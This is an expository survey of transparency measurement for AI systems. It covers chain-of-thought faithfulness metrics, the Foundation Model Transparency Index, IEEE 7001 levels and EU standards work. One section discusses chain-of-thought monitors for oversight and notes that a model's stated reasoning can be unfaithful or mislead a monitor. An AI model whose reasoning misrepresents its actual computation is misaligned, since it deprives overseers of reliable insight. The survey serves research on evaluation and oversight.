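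### Models whose reasons are known

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) checked seven scores by editing the facts that models rely on. Suppose one edited model treats Berlin as the capital of France and another treats London as the capital. Both answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but an explanation that cites Berlin is faithful only to the first model. For that model, a good score should rate the Berlin explanation above one that cites London.

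One study measured how often each score ranked the faithful explanation higher, on four tasks with two models. No score beat the guessing baseline of 0.5 in all eight combinations of task and model. The best score, which paraphrases part of the chain of thought and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly above 0.5 in five of them. Another score, which replaces the chain with dots and measures the loss of confidence in the answer, got 0.82 with one model and 0.28 with the other on the same task.

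The counterfactual test scored 0.000 every time, but this doesn't mean it is worse than guessing, because the formula counts ties as failures and a test with only two possible results often gives both explanations the same one. When Zaman and Srivastava reduced the dots test to pass or fail, its score fell from 0.82 to 0.008. The edits also seem to have worked badly on one task, where the models usually assigned a lower probability to the supposedly faithful explanation than to the other one.

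Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026), in *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, used tasks whose answers reveal which intermediate steps the model must have taken. On 3,066 labelled chains from ten models, most scores were close to chance and did worse on longer chains. The best score for whole chains reached 0.70, meaning it would rank a random faithful chain above a random unfaithful one 70% of the time. A different score did best on single steps, at 0.59. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* cautions that such labels depend on the particular tasks and interventions, so the scores might do better elsewhere.

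*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) gave a model random preferences so that it couldn't describe them correctly by using common sense. The model learned to choose products for fictional characters, one of whom might care about the noise and price of washing machines, and was then asked how much weight each character gives to each feature. Early in training, its choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its stated weights correlated at only 0.25 with its choices. Later, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83. A model can therefore perform well on a task long before it can describe how it does it.

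Atkinson and colleagues also compared the internal components that mattered for choosing with those that mattered for reporting. The similarity between the two sets averaged 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in those that didn't. This comparison is closer to the internal evidence that Parcalabescu and Frank wanted. But the accurate models all started from the later version and the inaccurate ones from the earlier version, so other effects of longer training may explain part of the difference.

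### Training on one score and checking the others

*Position* (2026) treats several of these tests as forms of self-consistency and proposes training models on them. If the tests measured a single property, training on one should improve the rest. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction with three small models in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*. For four tests that alter the chain of thought, training on one improved another in 45 of 72 comparisons on one data set and 51 of 72 on the other, compared with 36 expected on each if scores were equally likely to rise or fall.

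Sun and colleagues also used a test that makes the model forget the knowledge behind a reasoning step and checks whether its answer changes. They recommend training on this test because the gains carry over to other scores more consistently, but the difference is small. Training on it improved the other scores in 47 of 55 comparisons (85%), while training on the other scores improved this one in 40 of 48 (83%).

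### Faithfulness and monitorability

Someone who oversees a model may only need to know whether a reader of its reasoning would notice a problem. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, call a behaviour *monitorable* if a given kind of monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline can. This differs from faithfulness, which concerns how the reasoning relates to the model's computation rather than to a reader's verdict.

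A chain of thought can be faithful without being useful to a monitor, and vice versa. It could describe a chemical calculation faithfully but be too advanced for the monitor to spot a mistake in it. A model might also use a stock phrase whenever it follows a hint. A monitor could then learn to detect hint-following from the phrase, even if the phrase had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

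Li and colleagues present two case studies, but neither fully separates the properties. In the first, three language models judged another model's analyses of security flaws in code. The judges had the code, the reasoning and a reference answer, but they matched the human verdict only 42% of the time. Always choosing "correct" would have matched it 53% of the time. The evidence that the reasoning was faithful is also thin, since altering an internal direction linked to finding flaws changed the model's conclusion in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions.

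In the second study, a monitor identified which answers had changed after a hint from an authority, while seven analyses of the model's internals failed to find a compact mechanism. But a rule based only on the final answer did as well as the monitor, so the result doesn't show that the reasoning helped.

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) measures faithfulness and monitorability separately. For monitorability, a monitor reads only the chain of thought and tries to detect an influence that changed the answer. The score, g-mean², is the share of influenced cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of other cases it correctly clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores 0.

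The paper measures faithfulness with the prediction score from *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. This score also depends on the predictor that reads the explanation, because a better predictor may produce a higher score from the same explanation. Both scores can therefore rise without any change in the model, so researchers need to use the same monitor and predictor when they compare models.

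## The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on how much they disclose about their *foundation models*, the large general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, that developers adapt for many products. The scores discussed so far apply to programs, models or explanations rather than companies. Researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three editions of the index, each scoring every company out of 100.

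### How the index works

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023) breaks transparency down into 100 yes-or-no questions, called indicators. Of these, 32 concern the resources that go into a model (such as data, labour and computing power), 33 concern the model itself, and 35 concern its release and use. A company scores one point for each indicator it satisfies for its flagship model.

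Every indicator has a rule for awarding the point:

| Indicator | Question | What earns the point |
|---|---|---|
| Compute usage (2023) | "Is the compute required for building the model disclosed?" | A figure to one significant digit, such as 5 × 10²⁵ operations |
| Wages (2023) | "Are the wages for people who perform data labor disclosed?" | The wages, or a statement that the workers are unpaid |
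| Capabilities taxonomy (2025) | Which abilities did the developer train for? | A list of the abilities it specifically optimised in the later stages of training |

For the 2023 edition, the researchers searched the companies' public documents. Two of them independently decided whether to award each point and settled disagreements by discussion. The companies then had two weeks to object. Eight of the ten did, which raised their scores by 1.25 points on average.

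For the second edition, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same indicators but asked companies to report on each one themselves. The researchers published the final reports, so a company could earn points by revealing something for the first time. Companies revealed new information on 16.6 indicators on average, which added 14.2 points to the average score.

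*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition and rewrites most of the indicators. Seven companies filed reports, and the researchers used public sources to write reports on six others. Companies could again respond to their initial scores. Scores rose by an average of 9.71 points during this phase, and AI21 Labs gained 19.

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Who wrote the reports |
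|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 | Index team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (joint entry), 85 | Adept, 33 | Companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Seven companies; index team for six |

The December 2025 edition is the latest on the index's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the same study, not a 2026 edition.

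### Did transparency fall in 2025?

Stanford announced the 2025 results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (Stanford HAI, 2025). The average did fall by 17 points, but Wan and colleagues acknowledge that the indicators, the companies and the way of collecting information had all changed. Their published scores allow closer comparisons:

| Companies compared | 2024 average | 2025 average | Change |
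|---|---|---|---|
| All companies in each edition | 57.9 | 40.7 | −17.2 |
| The nine companies in both editions | 55.3 | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| The seven of those that filed reports both times | 56.0 | 54.1 | −1.9 |

About 11 points of the fall therefore come from the change in which companies were scored. The five that left after 2024 had averaged 62.6, while the four that joined (DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney) averaged 21.5.

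Much of the remaining fall comes from Anthropic and Mistral, which filed reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Their average score dropped from 53 to 32. Some of this drop reflects a real decline in transparency, since Mistral's 2024 flagship had public weights and its 2025 flagship did not. But outside researchers also can't award points for facts a company has never published.

In the 2025 edition, companies that filed reports averaged 54 in total and the others averaged 25. This gap could arise because filing reveals new information, or because companies that agree to file are more open anyway. To separate the two explanations, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that depend on something public, such as released weights or a change log. Companies that filed earned an average of 4.6 of these points, and the others earned 3.5. Every company earned two of the six, so the averages on the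 other four were 2.6 and 1.5. Companies that didn't file therefore scored 42% lower on those four indicators, compared with 54% lower in total. This suggests that the companies that filed were more open to begin with, though four indicators and 13 companies are limited evidence.

The seven companies that filed twice were not scored on the same test both times. Nine indicators stayed the same, 36 were adapted from old ones, and 55 were new. The researchers made some rules stricter, so a company could disclose as much as before and score lower. They also gave companies example answers for the first time, which may have raised scores. Although the average changed little, IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

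Six companies appear in all three editions, and their average went from 35.8 to 53.8 to 43.0. The rise in 2024 is easier to interpret because the indicators were the same as in 2023. For three companies, the model was the same too. OpenAI's score for GPT-4 went from 48 to 49, Meta's for Llama 2 from 54 to 60, and AI21 Labs's for Jurassic-2 from 25 to 75. AI21 Labs had published its first summary document for the model, along with an estimate of the carbon emissions from building it.

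The best evidence of a decline in 2025 is that some companies stopped disclosing facts they had disclosed before. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data, 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power. Neither gave this information for its 2025 model. Meta stopped saying how many chips it had used. The share of companies that agreed to file a report also fell, from 74% to 30%. This is good evidence that several large developers became less open, but the 17-point drop doesn't measure by how much.

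### Agreement between scorers

The two researchers agreed on 85.2% of initial decisions in 2023, 85.3% in 2024 and 89.4% in 2025. Bommasani and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.67 for 2023, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

These figures are for single indicators, but they allow a rough estimate of the error in a total. In 2025 the researchers disagreed on 138 decisions, or 10.6 per company. If each researcher was equally likely to have given the higher score in any disagreement, their two totals for a company would typically differ by about √10.6, or 3.3 points. Google scored 41 and Amazon 39, so their order is uncertain, although discussing the disagreements should have removed some of the error.

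Agreement doesn't reveal errors that both scorers share. In 2025 the team also had an AI agent search for information on the six companies that hadn't filed reports. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators, and missed information that they had found on eight. The 2023 edition relied on the team's own searches, so some of its scores may be too low.

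### Equal weights and different rankings

Giving every indicator one point looks neutral, but it makes a topic's weight depend on how many questions the researchers wrote about it. The 2025 edition has 12 indicators on how companies acquire data and five on risks. Google and Amazon change places on these two topics if each topic counts equally:

| | Data acquisition (of 12) | Risks (of 5) | Total points | Average of the two percentages |
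|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 4 | 1 | **5** | 27% |
| Amazon | 2 | 2 | 4 | **28%** |

Both methods are defensible. Counting points treats every question as equally important, while averaging the percentages treats every topic as equally important.

The same problem affects the full index. Google and Amazon each earned 35 points on the 15 major topics for which Wan and colleagues publish percentages. Those percentages average 42% for Amazon and 40% for Google. Google leads in the official total only because it earned more points on the smaller topics outside those 15.

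Some other rankings hardly depend on the weights. Anthropic earned 13 points that OpenAI did not, and OpenAI earned two that Anthropic did not, for its bug bounty and its policy on deleting data. OpenAI could overtake Anthropic only if those two indicators together outweighed the other 13. Google earned ten points that Amazon did not, and Amazon earned eight that Google did not, so a modest change of weights could reverse their order.

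Equal weighting can also count one fact several times. In 2024 the average score on data labour, a topic with seven indicators, rose from 17% to 50%. Bommasani and colleagues attribute much of the rise to three companies that said they used no outside data workers. Without those three, the average was 36%, which implies the three scored close to 100%. Each of them apparently earned about seven points from one fact, while a company that disclosed its energy use earned one point.

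It is also doubtful whether the indicators all reflect a single property. DeepSeek scored 32 in 2025 and OpenAI scored 35, but they disclosed very different things:

| Topic | DeepSeek | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 44% | 0% |
| Model information | 75% | 0% |
| Monitoring after release | 0% | 71% |
| Safeguards for downstream use | 0% | 100% |

DeepSeek and OpenAI got the same result on 53 of the 100 indicators. Two unrelated sets of answers with their totals would match on about 55, so DeepSeek's results don't help predict OpenAI's. With only 13 companies, researchers can't use factor analysis to find out how many properties the 100 indicators reflect.

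A composite index may not need its parts to correlate. Transparency may simply consist of disclosures about data, risks, labour and so on, as a household's spending consists of food, rent and travel. But disclosures, unlike spending, have no common unit. Bommasani and colleagues accept that indexes can be reductive and subjective because somebody has to choose, weight and grade the indicators. The right weights depend on the reader. A copyright lawyer needs to know about training data, while a hospital choosing a model may care more about risk tests. Both would learn more from the topic scores than from the total.

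### Disclosure and understanding

Bommasani and colleagues say explicitly that the index covers what companies share about their models, not whether anyone can explain a particular prediction. It therefore doesn't measure interpretability, and IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that people understand how its model, Granite 3.3, produces an answer.

A company earns only one point for releasing a model's weights, which outsiders need for most of the tests of circuits and latents. The company Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights, while Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba all released theirs and scored between 26 and 32. In the 2025 edition, a company can also earn a point if users can see intermediate text such as a chain of thought, even if the chain of thought is unfaithful.

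Disclosure also doesn't guarantee that readers understand the documents. The 2023 paper describes transparency as being visible and easily understood, but most indicators test only whether the information is there. A few went further in 2023, such as one that checked for demonstrations of a model's abilities that the general public could follow. In 2025 IBM's report listed risk scores, including 0.87 for deception, and explained that high scores are good. This is useful to a specialist who knows the test, but most readers couldn't tell from it how often the model deceives people. To measure understanding, researchers could give customers or regulators a company's report and then ask them questions about the model.

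### Earning points without informing anyone

The index's creators want companies to disclose more, so a company that aims for a higher score is not necessarily gaming the index. For example, Writer earned a point in 2024 for disclosing that building its model had taken 812 megawatt-hours of energy, which the public had not known. Companies can game the index when a rule awards a point for a statement that gives readers almost no information.

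Bommasani and colleagues warned in 2023 that their rules made this possible. They usually rounded half-points up, and they gave points to companies that explicitly said they did not share some information. The old indicator on capabilities accepted any clear description of several abilities, even an incomplete one. Wan and colleagues later judged that descriptions as broad as "text generation" were not useful and tightened the rule.

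Under the 2025 rules, a company that doesn't have a piece of information can still earn the point by saying so and naming the organisation it depends on for it. Suppose a firm rents all its computing power from one cloud provider. As the rule is worded, the firm could earn the points for energy use, carbon emissions and water use by naming the provider each time, without giving any figures. It could earn a fourth point for disclosing who the provider is. The researchers introduced the rule after discussions with companies, partly because developers can't report what their suppliers don't tell them. Regulators can at least see from these answers whom to ask for the figures.

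A company can also earn points for disclosing bad conduct. In an example from the 2023 paper, a developer that admits to paying data workers one cent an hour gets the point for wages, while one that pays $20 an hour but doesn't disclose it does not. This is correct for a measure of disclosure, but reading the score as a measure of responsibility would be a serious mistake. Bommasani and colleagues make the same distinction and recommend using the index alongside other measures of companies' practices.

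The index has several safeguards against empty answers. Two people score every indicator, and the team publishes the companies' reports so that others can check why each point was given. Giving a reason for withholding information doesn't count as disclosure. In 2025, Anthropic replied for 27 indicators that the information was proprietary, and Wan and colleagues treated this as a failure to disclose.

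The example answers introduced in 2025 make reports easier to compare, but companies can also see from them what a passing answer looks like. Almost every answer from IBM followed the format of the examples. Some of the newer indicators are harder to satisfy with a written answer alone. To earn the point for reproducible capability tests, a company has to release the code and prompts outsiders need to repeat the tests, and only AI21 Labs and IBM did so.

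## IEEE 7001 and the use of scores in standards

A low score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index can embarrass a company, but it doesn't keep a product off the market. Technical standards can have more force, because buyers write them into contracts and some laws treat meeting a standard as evidence of legal compliance.

In December 2021 the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) approved IEEE 7001-2021, a standard for the transparency of autonomous systems. It covers any system that makes its own decisions in response to data, including drones, chatbots and loan software. IEEE (2022) advertises "measurable, testable levels of transparency" that allow people to assess systems objectively.

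### Five groups and six levels

Alan Winfield chaired the working group, and he and several colleagues described its draft in *IEEE P7001* (2021). They define transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to someone with a stake in it. The information must be honest, must bear on the causes of some decision or behaviour, and must take a form that means something to that person. Different people need different information, so the standard grades each system separately for five groups:

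- **Users** need to know what the system is doing and why.
- **The general public and bystanders** need to know that they are dealing with a machine, and what data it collects about them.
- **Safety certifiers** need evidence of how the manufacturer tested the system.
- **Accident investigators** need a record of what happened.
- **Lawyers and expert witnesses** need the investigators' findings, along with company records such as ethical risk assessments.

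Each group has its own levels, from 0 to 5. The table lists the levels for users and for accident investigators. The user levels are in the wording of a late draft, which hardly differs from the published standard. The investigator levels are from Winfield and colleagues' shortened version for robots.

| Level | Users | Accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or no transparency | None |
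| 1 | Accessible information, including scenarios and general principles of operation | A device that records the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's latest activity | As level 2, but in an existing open or industry format, and with high-level decisions |
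| 4 | A brief, immediate explanation of the system's activity in a given situation | As level 3, with the reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and context | As level 4, with tools for visualising the log |

An assessor decides whether each property is demonstrably present. For most groups the levels are cumulative, so a robot at level 4 for accident investigators also satisfies levels 1 to 3. The levels for users are not cumulative, so a designer can offer an interactive guide in place of a manual.

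A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one group. In the draft, a user manual was enough to reach that level, and nearly every robot has one. Winfield and colleagues therefore consider a claim of compliance misleading on its own and want companies to report the result for every group.

### An assessment of a robot teddy bear

Winfield and colleagues illustrate the method with RoboTED, an imaginary teddy bear that connects to the internet, recognises faces through cameras in its eyes and uses a chatbot to talk to children.

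| Group | Levels reached | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 1 and 2 | A manual that warns parents about risks such as addiction and over-trust, and an interactive online guide |
| General public | 1 | RoboTED announces that it is a robot when it wakes |
| Safety certifiers | 2 | Certification under a European toy safety standard, with descriptions of the system and its testing |
| Accident investigators | 2 | A data log |
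| Lawyers and expert witnesses | 2 | An ethical risk assessment |

RoboTED's original design had no log. The risk assessment recommended one, and the transparency assessment assumes that the designers added it.

The result is most useful as a list of what is missing. If RoboTED told a child to do something dangerous, investigators could probably find out what it said but not why, because the standard doesn't require logs to include reasons below level 4.

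Assessors could disagree even in this simple case. Level 1 for investigators requires a device that can play back the situation around the robot, but the evidence mentions only a data log. One assessor might accept logged camera images as a recording, but if another did not, RoboTED would also fail level 2 because the scale is cumulative.

### Is a higher level more transparent?

Winfield and colleagues say that each level describes more transparency than the one below it. They also say they made the levels successively more demanding for designers, but a requirement can be harder to meet without providing more transparency.

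Level 3 for accident investigators requires both a standard log format and a record of high-level decisions. Suppose robot A logs its decisions and the reasons for them in its manufacturer's own format, while robot B logs only its decisions but uses a standard format. Robot B reaches level 3 and robot A stays at level 2, although investigators would learn more from A's log. The levels rank the two robots in the wrong order, which violates the representation condition. When Winfield and colleagues were writing, no standard log format existed for robots in general, so most robots couldn't have scored above level 2 whatever they recorded.

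The user levels are hard to rank because they offer different kinds of help. Someone deciding whether to buy a care robot may learn more from training material, while someone the robot has just bumped into may learn more from an explanation of that movement.

Levels 3 and 4 for users were beyond the state of the art in robotics in 2021. Developers can now provide the explanation function much more easily by attaching a language model that fluently answers almost any "why" question. Having this function doesn't show that the answers are true. The standard's definition excludes dishonest information, but to detect it, an assessor would need something like the faithfulness tests for self-explanations, which are unreliable.

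More explanation can also do harm. Winfield and colleagues cite a study by Kaur and colleagues in which explanation tools made people overconfident in a model.

### Would two assessors agree?

No published study seems to have had several assessors grade the same system under IEEE 7001. A similar exercise in AI security suggests that assessors would often differ by one level. In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade for 18 controls and differed by more than one level on only one. Agreement corrected for chance was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how the formula weighs large disagreements against small ones.

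The assessors disagreed mostly where documents described a practice but they had no evidence they could inspect that anyone enforced it. IEEE 7001 assessors would face the same problem, because much of the evidence for certifiers and lawyers consists of documents. A one-level difference would also matter a great deal if a contract required level 3.

Agreement can be far worse when people rate quality instead of checking for features. In *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), nine evaluators rated an interpretability system on qualities such as comprehensibility and trustworthiness. On average they gave the same rating only 32% of the time, about as often as expected by chance. The paper attributes this to evaluators with different expertise using the scale differently. Such low agreement is a reason to prefer IEEE 7001's present-or-absent test, though applying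 words such as "accessible" in the level definitions still requires judgment.

Averaging IEEE 7001's levels across groups would be a mistake. The levels are ordinal, so replacing the numbers with others in the same order can reverse which of two systems has the higher average. Levels for different groups also aren't on the same scale, since level 2 means interactive training for users but an ethical risk assessment for lawyers. Suppose one system is at level 2 for every group, and another is at 0 for accident investigators, 4 for lawyers and 2 for everyone else. Both average 2, but only the first would give investigators a log after a crash.

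### Tests of the levels

In *Mind The Gap*, Schor, Norval and colleagues (2024) tested the user levels with designers, one of the groups the standard is meant to guide. They surveyed 40 designers and interviewed 22 of them in late 2021.

In the survey, 19% of those who answered considered level 1 difficult to provide, and 81% considered level 5 difficult. Half considered level 2 difficult, compared with 35% for level 3 and 39% for level 4, so the middle of the scale didn't follow the order of difficulty that its creators intended.

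Each interviewee saw one level and one of two cases from the standard, either content moderation on a video site or a credit-scoring system. The standard recommends levels 1 to 3 in both cases. Four interviewees found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate. One said that explaining a refused loan would only frustrate applicants unless they also learned how to improve their credit score. A software engineer with 30 years' experience couldn't tell whether a design would satisfy level 1, because the definition didn't specify who the users were or what they needed to know.

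These are designers' opinions, and 13 of the 22 interviewees worked in France. Schor and colleagues didn't test whether users understand a system better at higher levels.

Other robot research involves users more directly but doesn't compare the levels either. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment with a transparency condition that followed IEEE 7001. In that condition, the robot gave more and better information, supported by gestures and signs. Because these changes were made together, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

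*Measuring Transparency in Intelligent Robots* (2024) presents a validated questionnaire that measures how transparent a robot's behaviour seems to people. In the study, making a robot more predictable also affected other aspects of how transparent it seemed. Researchers could use the questionnaire to compare robots built to different IEEE 7001 levels. Because it measures impressions, they would also need to check whether people predict the robots' behaviour correctly.

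### How cyclomatic complexity entered official guidance

Cyclomatic complexity (v) gained official backing while researchers were still disputing what it measured. In 1982 the US National Bureau of Standards published McCabe's *Structured Testing*, a guide to software testing based on v. The bureau's successor, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published an expanded version in 1996 as Special Publication 500-235 (Watson and McCabe, 1996). McCabe's firm wrote both guides, the second under a NIST contract, and the firm's website lists the 1996 guide in the research library for its metrics software. Readers could easily mistake the guides for independent government assessments, although the firm's authorship doesn't make the advice wrong.

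The guide's strongest argument concerns testing. In one example, a faulty function returns 1 for AB, where the right answer is 0, and 0 for AC, where the right answer is 1. It seems to count Bs instead of Cs. A set of tests can cover every branch and still miss the error, because inputs such as X and ABCX contain equal numbers of both letters. Watson and McCabe show that testing a full basis set of paths, which takes five tests here, always exposes the error. They also report an experiment in which this method was better at finding errors than covering every statement or branch.

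The guide also has a section on limiting v to 10 and an appendix covering 21 sets of earlier studies and industrial case studies, including some from AT&T and the US Army Missile Command. Better testing doesn't justify the limit, because a function that scores 30 can have 30 tests. To validate the limit, researchers would have to show that functions just above it cause more trouble than functions of the same length just below it. Eight years earlier, Shepperd had found little evidence that v measures anything about complexity beyond length.

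ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronic systems in road vehicles, recommends that programmers keep complexity low but sets no limit on v, so companies have to choose a metric and a threshold themselves. A limit of 10 can then enter a safety process through a company's coding rules or the default settings of its tools.

### Explainability standards and the EU AI Act

ISO/IEC TS 6254 (ISO, 2025), the newest international document on explainability, doesn't appear to set any metric, since its official summary mentions no score or pass mark. The document, published in September, describes methods for explaining AI systems and gives guidance on which ones suit which purposes. It classifies explanations by properties such as completeness, depth and the expertise of the audience.

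An earlier ISO report, from 2020, named continuity, consistency and selectivity as measurable qualities of an explanation. In *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability*, Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues (2021) considered what a metric would need for use under the European Union's AI Act, which was then only a proposal. They wanted it to help people assess risks, work for every kind of model, suit different readers and purposes, and give accessible and reproducible results. They did not require evidence that the score predicts what readers understand, and they treated the truth of an explanation as a separate matter, as Sovrano and Vitali's Degree of Explainability does.

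The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, and *harmonised standards* fill in the technical detail. European standards organisations write these standards at the European Commission's request. According to the Commission's Joint Research Centre, once the EU's Official Journal lists a harmonised standard, systems that follow it gain a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities presume that they meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Complying with IEEE 7001 or ISO/IEC TS 6254 alone doesn't have this effect.

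European committees can still borrow from IEEE 7001. Soler Garrido, Tolan and colleagues (2023), in *AI Watch*, reviewed a draft of the standard for the European Commission and recommended some of its content on logging and human oversight. They warned that the standard's highest levels may be hard to achieve or may depend on experimental methods, while the Commission had asked for consolidated and robust methods.

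The relevant European drafts belong to the prEN 18229 series. Part 1, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), went out for comment in May 2026. It covers choosing which events to log, reassessing that choice over time, and storing and protecting the logs. The events include those that help people analyse hazardous situations or that may indicate a substantial change to the system. It adds rules for remote biometric identification, such as recording who reviewed a match.

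It is unclear where the series will cover transparency. In March 2026, the Serbian standards institute's *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026) listed Part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight". The draft published by the German institute in August, *AI trustworthiness framework* (DIN, 2026), was titled only "Human oversight". The new title doesn't show whether the transparency requirements moved to another document or stayed in Part 3. The comment period closed on 7 October. Drafts don't carry a presumption of conformity, and either part could still change.

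How committees write these standards is also in dispute. The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry after Corporate Europe Observatory, a civil society group, complained about how transparent and inclusive the process is.

### How scores can mislead a committee

A presumption of conformity makes an invalid score more dangerous, because a system that passes a meaningless test may gain legal protection. A committee can create such a test by setting a threshold without data on what happens above and below it. For example, if the committee required a score of at least 0.7 on SAEBench's test of latent descriptions, useless descriptions could pass, because a judge that always predicts the latent is inactive can score slightly above 0.7.

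Committees may also choose a metric because tools already report it. Watson and McCabe recommended cyclomatic complexity (v) partly because, unlike a line count, it gives similar results across programming languages and coding styles. This consistency is convenient for a standard, but it isn't evidence of validity. It also depends on the tool, so a committee that sets a limit has to specify the counting rules too.

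If a standard lets companies choose the settings, they can manipulate their scores in the way Wickstrøm and colleagues demonstrated. Suppose the standard allows ten combinations of settings, and a bad system has a 20% chance of passing under each one. If the results are independent, a company that tries all ten has an 89% chance of passing at least once. The standards committee could fix the settings, though companies could then train their systems to do well under exactly those conditions. The committee could instead have the assessor pick the settings at random after the company submits its system.

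A score can be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses a system that detects a diabetic eye disease in photographs. The system agreed well with ophthalmologists, which supports using it for detection. Using it to decide which patients a particular clinic refers would need separate evidence. Similarly, evidence that v helps to plan tests doesn't justify using it to certify that code is easy to maintain.

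Mukundan and colleagues propose that institutions prepare a "Validity Case", which states the claim behind a decision, the evidence for it and the limits of its use. If the evidence is insufficient, the institution has to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider the decisions it affected. The proposal concerns claims that AI systems generate about people, but a committee could apply it to its own thresholds.

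### The case for imperfect requirements

Standards committees can reply that waiting for a validated measure of transparency would leave products without basic safeguards. Aircraft carry flight recorders although nobody has a validated scale of their transparency, and Winfield and colleagues credit accident investigation with much of aviation's safety record. An assessor can easily check that a robot has a recorder, and the recorder is useful whether or not the standard's levels are in the right order.

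The levels can also make companies explain their choices. In another example from Winfield and colleagues, an imaginary manufacturer plans a hospital cleaning robot and chooses level 3 for accident investigators. It decides against levels 4 and 5 because the robot has few behaviours and doesn't learn. An outsider can challenge that reasoning, for instance if a later version of the robot learns.

Many committees prefer *process requirements*, which govern how a company works, to minimum scores. A rule that companies must keep reassessing which events to log can apply to very different systems, doesn't go out of date when the technology changes, and gives developers no number to train against. But a company can follow a process on paper without making its product more transparent. Soler Garrido and colleagues reached a similar view of IEEE 7000, a related standard on ethical design, and recommended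 adding concrete technical specifications to it.

A committee could combine both approaches for logs by specifying what a log must contain and then testing it in a staged accident. If investigators can't find the cause from the log alone, the log fails, whatever its level. Explanations are harder to test this way because their readers and purposes vary. Until researchers show that people do better with systems that score above some threshold, a standard could require companies to publish their explanation scores and settings but not to reach a pass mark.
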